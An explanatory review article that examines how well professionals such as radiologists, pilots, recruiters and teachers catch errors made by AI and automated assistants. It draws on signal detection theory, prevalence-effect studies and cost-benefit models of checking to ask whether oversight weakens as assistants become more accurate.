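# Can professionals be trained to catch errors from increasingly capable AI assistants?

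## What it takes to catch a machine's error

Doctors, pilots, programmers and other professionals now do much of their work with automated systems. An autopilot flies the aircraft, a program marks suspicious areas on a scan, and a language model writes code. Here, "assistant" means any automated system or AI that gives a professional advice, a diagnosis, an alert or finished work to check. Assistants make mistakes, and law and custom generally make the human responsible for noticing them. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. Researchers have studied for decades how well people do this and whether training helps. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded that simple practice does not stop people from checking too little, and that training or instructions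 do not stop them from deferring to a faulty machine.

### The steps of a check

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) tested how 20 radiology residents responded to AI estimates of breast cancer risk, half of which were deliberately wrong. For example, a lesion with the features of cancer might come with an estimate that was far too low. Each resident read 15 invented written cases, rated each one on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast findings, and then chose what to do next, such as a biopsy or a routine follow-up. Even when residents rated a case correctly despite a wrong estimate, they chose the plan that fitted the AI's mistake 19.4% of the time.

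A check can go well through most of its steps and still fail at the end. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. For one person checking one output, a slightly finer division is useful: the person decides to check, gathers independent evidence, compares it with the output, objects, and corrects.

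To catch a machine's error, a person must first decide to check its work. Complacency means checking a machine less often or less thoroughly than its reliability warrants, so a person who rarely checks a nearly perfect machine may be using their time sensibly. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency arises when several tasks compete for attention, and Gaube and colleagues add that productivity targets can reward accepting a machine's output quickly.

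Gathering evidence means that the resident forms a view from the findings and not from the estimate. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) asked residents why they had revised their readings after seeing an AI's opinion. Where only their confidence had changed, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI rather than anything new they had found in the image.

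Even evidence gathered independently of the machine may repeat its errors, because cases that are hard for the machine are often hard for people too. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on matters ranging from skin cancer to fake news. They worked out what would happen if a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, settled each disagreement between the first person and the AI. In disagreements where the AI was wrong, the second person ruled against it only 47% of the time.

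Comparison fails when the checker has the evidence in view but does not see that the output conflicts with it. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, one false AI mark labeled an infundibulum, a harmless widening at the root of a small brain artery, as an aneurysm. A reader has to know what an infundibulum looks like to dismiss the mark, and inexperienced readers dismissed such marks far less often than experienced ones.

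To object to an output, a checker must consider a doubt strong enough to act on, and to correct it, the checker needs the skill and authority to replace it with something better. Gaube and colleagues warn that organisations sometimes make overseers responsible for harm without giving them the power to prevent it. The person who notices an error may also not be the one who fixes it. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a human and several AI agents ran three laboratory experiments together. The human caught a fair number of the agents' errors but made only one fix, to the software link between the agents and the X-ray instrument.

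Researchers also sort failures by what the machine did. A commission error is following wrong advice. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites the lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations that a language model had invented. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not report it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an eye-tracking experiment in which breast-screening readers using an AI missed more of the cancers it had overlooked than they did when reading alone. Omission errors are hard to guard against because there is no suspect output to examine. The checker has to search the whole case as if the assistant were absent, which gives up much of the time the assistant was meant to save.

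Overreliance means accepting wrong outputs that the person could have rejected, and underreliance means rejecting correct ones. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that both are behaviours, distinct from trust. Agreement with a wrong output is a poor measure of overreliance, because the person might have made the same mistake alone. Many researchers therefore ask for a first answer, show the machine's answer, and count how often people switch. In Berger and colleagues' data, people who were right at first switched to the AI's wrong answer about 20% of the time, while people who were wrong at first rejected the AI's correct answer about 66% of the time. Underreliance was thus more common in these datasets, where the AI was right in 77% of cases.

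### Measuring a checker

Two rates describe a checker's performance. The catch rate, h, is the share of the assistant's errors that the checker notices. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of the assistant's correct outputs that the checker wrongly rejects. Neither means much alone, since a person who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%. When the people in Berger and colleagues' datasets disagreed with the AI, they rejected 80% of its wrong answers but also 66% of its right ones.

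Signal detection theory, a standard model in psychology, turns the two rates into two more informative quantities. The model supposes that every output gives the checker some amount of evidence of a fault. Wrong outputs give more on average, but the two bell curves overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the curves in standard deviations, and it expresses how well the checker can tell wrong outputs from right ones. The criterion, c, is how much evidence the checker demands before objecting. If both curves have the same spread, then

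d′ = z(h) − z(f)  and  c = −½ [z(h) + z(f)],

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A c of zero is neutral, and a positive c means reluctance to object. The 80% and 66% above give a d′ of only about 0.4 and a c of about −0.6. In other words, these people resisted the AI readily but with little ability to tell when resistance was right. Overall accuracy can conceal this sort of thing, as *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out, because two groups may score equally well while demanding different amounts of evidence.

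A checker's own competence limits how many AI errors they can catch. In Berger and colleagues' model for tasks with two possible answers, people catch an error only if they would have been right alone and then keep their answer. Someone who is right 70% of the time and keeps 80% of those answers when the AI is wrong catches 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of its errors. This calculation assumes that human and machine errors are independent. If both tend to fail on the same cases, the true figure is lower.

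In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured how well people with teaching experience caught an AI assistant's errors. The assistant is a language-model system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts first scored 12 videos on their own. In a second round, they saw the assistant's score and reasons for each of the 120 items, rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had planted errors by moving 34 of the assistant's scores by at least two points. The experts knew that the assistant could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores. The researchers later discarded eight alterations as invalid, leaving 26 planted errors to compare with 80 scores that were correct to within a point.

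If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as an objection, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct outputs. Their sensitivity is then −0.15 − (−1.28), or about 1.1, and their criterion is about 0.7. So the experts could tell good scores from bad ones moderately well, but they were reluctant to object. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion, they would have caught about 71% of the errors but also rejected about 29% of the correct outputs. A course that only shifted them to a neutral criterion would appear to have greatly improved their error-catching, although they would be no better at telling good scores from bad ones.

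The experts also caught larger errors more often, finding 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. They could not catch some errors at all. One biology video placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division, and all twelve experts accepted this in the first round, while the assistant flagged it. If the assistant had made the same mistake, probably none of them would have objected.

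The experts seldom changed their own scores. They revised 21% of their ratings where the assistant's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct, a small difference given how markedly their agreement with the assistant differed between the two cases. Dong and colleagues conclude that detecting an error does not imply revising. That is true, but the experts had committed to their own scores beforehand, so one who spotted a planted error and left a sound score unchanged did what a checker should. The residents who read a case correctly and then adopted the AI's plan are better evidence that correction can fail after detection succeeds.

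### The arithmetic of review

Suppose that a share p of the assistant's outputs is wrong. A checker reviews all of them, puts right every error caught, and spoils a correct output with every false alarm. The share of wrong outputs after review is

p(1 − h) + (1 − p)f.

The first term is the errors the checker missed, and the second is the errors the checker introduced. The table applies the formula to 10,000 outputs and a checker with a catch rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 2%.

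| Error rate before review | Errors before | Errors missed | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors after | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 400 | 180 | 580 | 5.8% |
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 190 | 390 | 3.9% |
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 198 | 238 | 2.4% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 4 | 200 | 204 | 2.0% |

The same checker who reduces a 5% error rate would more than double a 1% error rate. If p is the assistant's error rate, h is the share of errors the checker catches, and f is the false-alarm rate (the share of correct outputs the checker rejects), review reduces errors only when ph is larger than (1 − p)f, or equivalently when p is above f/(f + h). For this checker, that threshold is about 3.2%. As the assistant improves, there are fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to reject by mistake, so the false-alarm rate increasingly determines the result. At a 1% error rate, about three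 of every four objections are mistaken.

The formula assumes that all errors are equally bad, although a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary second scan. It also assumes that h and f stay fixed as p changes, which may well be false. And in many workplaces an objection leads to a second look rather than directly to a wrong replacement. To allow for this, let r be the chance that a caught error is properly repaired, and s the chance that a false alarm does real damage. The remaining error rate is then p(1 − hr) + (1 − p)fs. If repairs always succeed and only one false alarm in ten does damage, the checker in the table cuts a 1% error rate to 0.6%. Whether a very accurate assistant is worth reviewing can therefore depend less on the checker's accuracy than on what happens after an objection.

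Correcting errors deserves as much attention as detecting them. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates payment review in the main US food-assistance programme. In its standard case, the AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect and human reviewers correct 80% of those flagged, so 64% of the detectable errors are corrected. When review relied on AI flags alone, 17 jurisdictions reached the target for payment errors whichever of the two rates was lowered to 60%.

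### What improvement in the assistant can change

Discussions of better assistants often conflate three questions that can have different answers. The first is whether people catch a smaller share of errors as the assistant improves (whether h falls as p falls). The second is whether more errors get through in total, which depends on p(1 − h). The third is whether people lose the ability to do the task themselves.

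If an assistant's error rate falls from 5% to 1% and the checker's catch rate halves from 60% to 30%, missed errors fall from 2% of outputs to 0.7%. They would fall even if the checker caught nothing, because only 1% of outputs would contain errors. But missed errors can rise when the assistant improves less. If its error rate falls from 5% to 4% and the catch rate drops from 60% to 40%, missed errors rise from 2% to 2.4%. An organisation that gives a better assistant ten times as much work may also see more errors in total, even at a lower rate.

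A catch rate can fall without people becoming careless. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that errors become harder to detect as AI grows more capable, because its outputs are more convincing. Based on the EduPanel figures, for example, if an assistant stopped making three-point and four-point errors but kept making two-point ones, the experts' catch rate would fall to 29% with no change in their effort or skill.

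Deskilling means losing an ability by letting a machine do the work. Measuring it requires a separate test in which people work without the assistant. A person can still be fully able to read a scan but not bother to do so when an AI has already given an answer. Someone whose skill has weakened can also keep catching the AI's errors for a while, if the errors it still makes are obvious enough.

Answering the question about the catch rate requires experiments with assistants that rarely err, and few exist. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues made half of their AI estimates wrong. Sánchez describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists saw ten correct suggestions, meant to establish the system's credibility, and then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. Sánchez also reviews a trial with 44 physicians in which the erroneous version of the AI advice had faults in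 three of six cases. Dong and colleagues altered 28% of their assistant's scores. Only six of the 86 scores they left alone, about 7%, were off by more than a point, so even in this experiment planted errors were about four times as common as natural ones of comparable size.

Researchers raise the error rate and pool results across readers largely for practical reasons. Professionals' time is expensive, and each error a participant sees gives only one observation of whether that participant catches it. Showing a radiologist 12 errors takes 40 mammograms at Dratsch and colleagues' error rate and 1,200 at an error rate of 1%. Even with 12 errors, the estimate of a single reader's catch rate has a standard error of roughly 14 percentage points if the true rate is near one half.

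Participants who meet a fault in every second or third case of an experiment have good reason to stay suspicious, and they have no chance to get used to months of correct output. People also tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect). The catch rates in these experiments are therefore probably too high for work with an assistant that errs once in a hundred or a thousand outputs. It is difficult to say by how much, particularly as participants may take less care in an experiment, where their answers have no consequences, than they would with a patient. Comparisons within an experiment are more reliable. If trained participants catch more errors than untrained ones at an error rate of 30%, the training probably helped, but the size of the benefit at 1% is unknown until someone measures it.

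## How rare errors escape attention

When errors become rare, a checker with the same skill and motives can catch a smaller share of them. This happens partly because people stop looking closely at a machine that has been working well, and partly because people who expect few errors want stronger evidence before they object. Aviation psychologists have mainly studied where people look, while vision scientists have mainly studied how people search and decide.

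### Watching an automated gauge

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people operate a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while a program monitored the aircraft's systems and dealt with malfunctions. They also had to notice any malfunctions the program missed. The program's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people working with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting the program's failures than people working with variable reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and variations in reliability made no difference.

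A year earlier, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) described a very similar experiment with 24 participants. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions, in which the pointer of one of four gauges moved off centre. The program caught 14 of them (87.5%) at high reliability and nine (56.25%) at low reliability, leaving the participant to catch the other two or seven. When the program missed a malfunction, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to press the right key. The variable group's detection rate rose above 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. The researchers switched the program off for the last 20 minutes, so the participants had to catch every malfunction themselves. The constant group then improved but still did worse than the variable group.

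One result of the 1992 experiment counts against the idea that people miss failures because they are rare. Within the constant group, people whose program left them two malfunctions per block did not differ significantly from people whose program left them seven. The program's consistency from one block to the next mattered instead. This evidence is limited, because 24 people spread over four conditions could easily fail to show a moderate difference, and even the lower rate was one failure every five minutes, which is not rare.

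Singh, Singh and Saha (2007), in *Monitoring Performance and Mental Workload in an Automated System*, repeated the comparison with 80 non-pilots. People detected 59% of failures when the automation's reliability varied and 41% when it was constant. Doubling their practice with the automation from 30 to 60 minutes made no significant difference. However, the constant program was always 87.5% reliable, while the variable one averaged about 72%, so the variable group also met more failures. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of constant reliability from the effect of rarer failures. The variable group also raised more false alarms, which suggests that some of its advantage came from being more willing to respond.

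Other researchers have made failures much rarer. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) had the automation fail only once in a session, and people with several tasks to do were less likely to notice the failure late in the session than early on. In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) ran two studies in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays, and tested whether they would detect a single automation failure over three sessions. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring, and performance fell as reliability rose, as people gained experience with the system, and as the displays became harder to interpret. The level of reliability therefore seems to matter when systems are as dependable as those in real use, even though a change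 from 56% to 87.5% made no measurable difference in 1992.

### The prevalence effect

Vision scientists study rare events by having people search images for a target without an AI assistant. They vary the prevalence, which is the share of images that contain a target. Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people miss far more targets when targets are rare. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), later researchers also found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the same pattern in blood-cell labelling.

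Becker and colleagues describe three possible causes. People may stop searching sooner because they have learned that there is usually nothing to find. They may demand a closer match before they call something a target. And their eyes may be less strongly drawn to objects that share the target's features. Targets can be very rare in professional work. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe write in *Errors in visual search* that perhaps 5–10% of screening mammograms contain something worth following up, and only three or four in a thousand show cancer.

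*Taking prevalence effects on the road* (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022) tested whether drivers miss more hazards when hazards are rare. Licensed drivers watched dashboard camera clips, each a third of a second long, and reported whether each clip contained a hazard, such as a braking car or an animal on the road. Each of the 16 participants in the first experiment did one session in which half the clips contained a hazard and another in which 4% did. Participants missed 39.7% of hazards when hazards were rare, compared with 18.2% when they were common. Their false alarm rate was 1.4% when hazards were rare and 8.6% when they were common. They could tell hazards from ordinary traffic about as well in both sessions (d′ was 2.53 when hazards were rare and 2.31 when they were common, not a significant difference), but they were much less willing to report a hazard when hazards were rare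 (the criterion was 0.99, compared with 0.24).

The effect depended on feedback. In the first experiment, participants learned after every clip whether they had been right. Two further groups of 16 received less information.

| Feedback after each clip | Hazards missed at 50% prevalence | Hazards missed at 4% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong, every time | 18.2% | 39.7% |
| Only after a missed hazard | 16.1% | 25.6% |
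| None | 23.6% | 26.6% |

Without feedback, the difference was small and not statistically significant, presumably because people did not learn how rare hazards were. Feedback at work often reveals more false alarms than misses. Kosovicheva and colleagues point out that drivers mostly find out about the times they braked for nothing. A checker would similarly learn to object less, because colleagues will usually point out a mistaken objection, while a missed error may stay hidden for months.

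The researchers also tried two simple remedies. Letting people change their answer after each clip had little effect, so the misses were not just slips of the finger. In the last experiment, 32 people saw hazards in 10% of clips in one session and in 1% in another. Half of them first read a one-screen warning that people often miss rare events. Across both groups, people missed 36.6% of hazards at 10% prevalence and 56.9% at 1%, and the warning made no significant difference. Each participant saw only five hazards in the 1% session, so a small benefit could have gone undetected, but the warning clearly did not solve the problem.

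### Why a sensible checker objects less often

Some of this behaviour is reasonable. Suppose that a checker has a sensitivity of d′ = 2, considers a missed error and a false alarm equally bad, and wants to make as few mistakes as possible. The checker should then object whenever the output is more likely to be wrong than right, given both the evidence and the error rate p. Under the signal detection model with equal spreads, the best criterion is

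c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′.

When half the outputs are wrong, the logarithm is zero and the checker should favor neither accepting nor rejecting an output. As errors become rarer, the same sign of a fault is more likely to be a coincidence, so the checker should require stronger evidence before rejecting an output. The table shows the results for 100 outputs.

| Error rate | Weight of a missed error relative to a false alarm | Best criterion | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected |
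|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 84% | 16% | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| 10% | 1 | 1.10 | 46% | 1.8% | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 1 | 2.30 | 10% | 0.05% | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 99 | 0 | 84% | 16% | 0.16 | 15.7 |

The catch rate falls from 84% to about 10%, even though the checker is just as able and motivated to be right. But the number of errors missed per 100 outputs also falls, from about eight to five and then to one.

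The last row changes only how bad a missed error is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is k times as bad, the odds (1 − p)/p in the formula are divided by k. At a 1% error rate the odds are 99 to 1, so a k of 99 brings the checker back to neutral and restores the 84% catch rate. But the checker also rejects about 16% of correct outputs, and roughly 19 of every 20 objections are mistaken. That many false alarms may be acceptable for a possible cancer if an objection leads only to a second look, but would be absurd for a spelling correction.

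If misses and false alarms are weighted equally, the best criterion for the drivers in the road study at 4% prevalence would be about 1.3, which would catch roughly half of the hazards. Their actual criterion was 0.99 and they caught 60%, so they were more willing to report hazards than this ideal. Their misses still matter, since on a real road most people would consider hitting a pedestrian far worse than braking for nothing.

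### Experiments that vary the AI's accuracy

The road study varied how often hazards occurred but had no AI assistant. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) varied the accuracy of a simulated AI. Online workers looked at 120 cloudy images and decided whether each contained a perfect letter T among similar shapes with off-centre crossbars. The AI drew a box around any shape it identified as a T, but it sometimes boxed the wrong shape or missed a real T. Participants knew that the AI could be wrong, but received no feedback on their answers.

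In the main test of accuracy, 208 experienced workers each used an AI that was right between 50% and 95% of the time. As the AI's accuracy increased, their overall accuracy rose from 87% to 97%. But in images without a T, they rejected false boxes significantly less often with the 95% AI than with the 50% one, even though they only had to look at the letter inside the box. Unmarked Ts were much harder to catch because participants had to search the whole image. When the AI was 90% accurate, participants found only 52% of the unmarked Ts, whereas a separate group working without AI found about 74% of all Ts.

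Three further experiments, with less selected workers, gave a less consistent picture. The table shows the catch rates for comparable conditions.

| Experiment and type of AI error | AI 70% accurate | AI 80% accurate | AI 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced workers: false box | 94% | 97% | 89% |
| Experienced workers: unmarked T | 66% | 67% | 52% |
| AI makes one type of error: false box | 78% | 74% | 64% |
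| AI makes one type of error: unmarked T | 48% | 43% | 37% |
| Instruction to classify every image correctly: false box | 41% | 33% | 55% |
| Instruction to classify every image correctly: unmarked T | 28% | 20% | 30% |
| Instruction to look out for AI errors: false box | 49% | 64% | 63% |
| Instruction to look out for AI errors: unmarked T | 35% | 35% | 41% |

The upper half of the table shows declines, but those in the experiment with one type of error were not statistically significant. The lower half shows none. The figures for the more accurate AIs are imprecise because most participants saw only four errors of each type at 90% accuracy and two at 95%. Matzen and colleagues also acknowledge that the workers had little reason to try hard.

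Better AI left fewer errors uncorrected even where workers caught a smaller share of them. The experienced workers caught about 80% of false boxes and unmarked Ts combined when the AI was 70% accurate, and about 70% when it was 90% accurate. But the number of these errors dropped from 24 to eight per 120 images, so the number the workers missed fell from about 4.8 to 2.4.

*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reviews a face-matching experiment by Carragher and Hancock with two AI systems of very different accuracy. People relied more on the more accurate one even without knowing how accurate it was, but did significantly worse when its advice was wrong. In another face-matching experiment, by Fysh and Bindemann, a round of entirely correct advice, with feedback, led people to make more errors when later advice was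 wrong.

Kokje and colleagues' own experiments found less evidence of such effects. Their participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from a real AI that was about 93% accurate. In one experiment, 94 people saw a label stating that the AI was 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy, although the same AI produced all the advice. The label did not significantly affect performance when the advice was wrong. In another experiment with 78 people, the two photographs showed different people in 50%, 10% or 5% of pairs. The proportion of mismatches did not significantly affect accuracy, although participants became more inclined to call pairs a match when mismatches were rare.

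These results are weaker evidence against the prevalence effect than they might seem. The 5% condition contained only two mismatched pairs, and participants received no feedback. The effect also disappeared without feedback in the road study. Kokje and colleagues note the same pattern in earlier work on face matching, where people missed a larger share of mismatches when these were rare in an experiment with feedback, but not in two experiments without it. More importantly, the AI was wrong on three of 40 pairs in every condition, so the experiment varied how often mismatches appeared rather than how often the AI erred.

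A longer run of correct output does not always make errors harder to catch, either. In one simulator experiment, it made no significant difference whether a failure followed 5 or 20 correct diagnoses. On balance, people probably catch a smaller share of errors as an assistant improves, but the size of the fall varies widely between tasks, and researchers could not detect it in several experiments. None of these AI experiments tested an assistant that was more than 95% accurate.

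### Less willing or less attentive

If the catch rate does fall, the remedy depends on the cause. A stricter criterion for objecting lowers catches and false alarms together and leaves sensitivity unchanged, as in the road study. Clear feedback, or a change in what the organisation counts as a serious mistake, might reverse it. A loss of attention lowers catches without reducing false alarms. A lower threshold for objecting doesn't help a person who never looks at the gauge, who instead needs time, fewer competing tasks, or a reason to look. The flight-simulator results fit a loss of attention better, because the problem vanished when people had only the gauges to watch.

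In practice, it is hard to tell whether someone is giving up searches early or has become stricter about what counts as a target. Someone who stops early finds fewer targets but also comes across fewer objects that could cause a false alarm, so they may appear only to have become stricter. The road study largely avoids this problem because its clips last a third of a second, which leaves little opportunity to stop looking, but most professional work does not avoid it. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that perhaps 70% of the lesions radiologists miss on mammograms are visible enough to attract their gaze, so looking in the right place is often not enough to catch a lesion.

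Li and colleagues also distinguished lapses from limits of ability by showing people the same search images twice. Someone who misses 10% of targets purely by chance will miss only about 1% both times, while someone who always misses the same 10% will miss all of them both times. Misses were almost entirely random when the letters were clearly visible, but people repeatedly missed some of the faint letters on a noisy background. A second look can catch many random misses, but it does little to catch an error that the checker does not know how to recognise.

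Attempts to make people search more thoroughly have a poor record. Becker and colleagues list several that failed to remove the prevalence effect, including a forced delay before answering and an eye tracker that showed people which areas they had not yet examined. Filming people improved detection overall, but they still missed rare targets more often than common ones. Becker and colleagues had more success in their own experiments when they mixed in extra images with known targets. People then found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms, which suggests that they searched better rather than just saying yes more often. The benefit depended, however, on how closely the known targets resembled the real ones.

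Instructions can also redirect attention. In one of Matzen and colleagues' experiments, some participants were told that images without a T were the most important to classify correctly. They spent longer on images that the AI had left unmarked. With the 70% accurate AI, they found 51% of the unmarked Ts, compared with 28% among people told that all images were equally important. With the 90% accurate AI, the gap was smaller, at 38% against 30%. Warning people specifically about unmarked Ts did not help. The successful instruction seems to have worked partly because it gave people something to do on every image, whereas the warning asked them to watch for a kind of error.

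### From search tasks to diagnoses and programs

A wrong diagnosis or a faulty program may look exactly like a correct one, so an attentive checker can still miss it, whereas a pointer that moves off centre is obvious to anyone who looks at it. In a study by Dong and colleagues, experts checking an AI's teaching scores missed more than half of the planted errors, even though they had no competing task such as flying an aircraft. Those errors were common, so rarity can hardly explain the misses. In work of this kind, rarity probably lowers a catch rate that is already modest.

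A doctor or programmer, however, has much more freedom than a participant in a search experiment. They can run a test, look up a source or ask a colleague, and they can spend an hour on one output and glance at another. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people working with AI agents, participants reported adjusting their oversight to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Some reduced it deliberately, while others didn't notice at the time that they had, and one recalled that an invented citation "snapped me out of it". These are self-reports, but they suggest that the decision to check, which also depends on effort and pay, has more influence at work than in a laboratory where participants must respond to every image.

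What counts as a rare error is also less clear in a long piece of work. Suppose an assistant gets one line of code in 500 wrong, and its errors are independent. About 63% of its 500-line programs will contain an error. A reviewer who judges whole programs will often find something and has good reason to keep looking, even though almost every line is correct. If the assistant improves to one wrong line in 50,000, only about 1% of those programs will contain an error, and the reviewer will be in much the same position as a driver in the 1% condition of the road study.

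The number of competing tasks probably matters as much as the profession. A radiologist who reads one scan at a time is in some ways like the flight-simulator participants who only had to watch the gauges and detected failures well. A programmer who writes one part of a system while several AI agents work on others is more like the participants who also had to steer and manage fuel.

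## Why a more accurate assistant gives less reason to check

Rare errors can dull attention, but they also make checking less worthwhile. Checking takes time and effort, so a reasonable person does it only when the expected benefit is greater. Suppose a missed error costs $100, a check costs $2 of the person's time, and a check catches 80% of errors. At an error rate of p, a check saves p × 0.8 × $100 on average, which is more than $2 only when p is above 2.5%. At an error rate of 3%, the person checks everything and 0.6% of outputs end up wrong. At 2%, the person stops checking and 2% end up wrong, so more than three times as many errors get through even though the assistant makes a third fewer.

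The person has still chosen sensibly. At 3%, the average cost per output is 2 for the check plus 0.6 for the remaining errors. At 2% it is just 2, all of it from errors. In general, if C is the cost of a check, h the catch rate and L the loss from a missed error, checking pays when

p > C / (hL).

A checker who bears only part of the loss has less reason to check. If an employee bears 20 of the 100, the employee's threshold rises to 12.5%. At an error rate of 10%, the employer wants every output checked because that would cut the average cost from 10 to 4, but the employee has no reason to do it.

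### A model of a recruiter

Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, modelled this problem for a recruiter who must decide whether a job applicant is good enough to interview. An AI gives each applicant a score x between 0 and 1. Good applicants tend to get high scores and bad ones low scores, and a number a expresses how precise the AI is. At a = 1 the scores are pure noise, and as a grows they approach certainty. If half of all applicants are good, the chance that an applicant with score x is good is

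xᵃ⁻¹ / [xᵃ⁻¹ + (1 − x)ᵃ⁻¹].

A score of 0.2, for example, means a 20% chance when a = 2 but only a 6% chance when a = 3.

The recruiter can follow the score without effort or study the application, which in the model always leads to the right decision. Studying takes effort equal to C, and a correct decision is worth 1, so studying is worthwhile only when the chance that the applicant is good lies between C and 1 − C. These limits correspond to two score thresholds. The recruiter rejects applicants below the lower threshold, accepts those above the upper one, and studies only the applications in between. With a more precise AI, more applicants score below the lower threshold or above the upper one. The table shows the results when C is 0.1.

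| Accuracy of the AI alone | Applications decided without study | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 20% | 1.0% |
| 87.5% | 59% | 1.6% |
| 93.8% | 80% | 1.1% |
| 96.9% | 90% | 0.7% |

Joint accuracy is perfect with a useless AI, because the recruiter studies everything, and with a flawless AI, but it is lower in between. The recruiter still gains from each improvement in the table, because the effort saved outweighs the extra mistakes. But an employer who cares only about correct decisions is worse off when the AI improves from 75% to 87.5%.

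The left side of the U depends on the assumption that effort guarantees the right answer, which means people with a useless AI get perfect results. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that this is unrealistic and expects a J shape if effort only helps. The dip is also smaller if people add little when they do work, because less is lost when a better AI leads them to put in less effort.

What people do with the time they save also matters. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, modelled a worker who divides limited time among several projects. In their model, a better AI always improves total output if the worker judges its ability correctly, because the saved effort goes into more projects. But if the worker overrates the AI, effort falls too far, and a better AI can reduce total output over some range.

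### The experiment with 181 recruiters

Dell'Acqua tested the prediction by hiring 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform. They earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy. Each judged 44 applications for a software job only on the applicant's mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' skills, so each had a known right answer. The recruiters judged four applications alone and then eight with their AI, getting feedback after each. The results come from the remaining 32, which they judged without feedback.

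Recruiters received either no AI, an AI that was 75% accurate, an AI that was 85% accurate, or perfect predictions. They knew roughly how accurate their AI was. The table gives averages adjusted for the recruiters' characteristics and excludes 19 people who failed an attention check.

| AI | Followed the AI | Correct decisions | Score from 1 to 10, including confidence | Seconds per application | Clicks per application |
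|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 | 8.1 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 | 8.7 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 | 8.2 |
| Perfect | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 | 8.1 |

People with the worse AI were correct one percentage point more often than people with the better one, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The difference was borderline on the score that also counted their confidence (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments). The 11-second difference in time was clear, but the difference in clicks, which Dell'Acqua used to measure effort, was not significant.

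The time results only partly fit the model. The model predicts the most effort from people with no AI, but they spent ten seconds less per application than people with the 75% accurate AI. People with the 85% accurate AI took about as long as people with none. So the better AI did not clearly make recruiters work less than they would have alone. The worse AI made them work more, perhaps because they had to resolve disagreements with it.

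If the AIs were exactly as accurate as stated, the table also implies that recruiters overrode about 95% of the 75% accurate AI's wrong recommendations and 31% of its right ones. With the 85% accurate AI, they overrode about 52% of the wrong recommendations and 22% of the right ones. Missed errors would have risen from about 1% of applications to 7%, even though the second AI made fewer errors. These figures need caution, because a 95% catch rate is hard to believe for people who were right only 72% of the time alone. But they suggest that accuracy barely changed because recruiters with the better AI let more errors through while overriding fewer correct recommendations.

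Jason Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, objects that the groups were given different instructions as well as AIs of different quality. The instructions described the 85% accurate AI as performing "very well" with "a few mistakes", and the 75% accurate AI as performing "well" with "some mistakes". Collins suspects that this wording mattered more than the percentages. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort.

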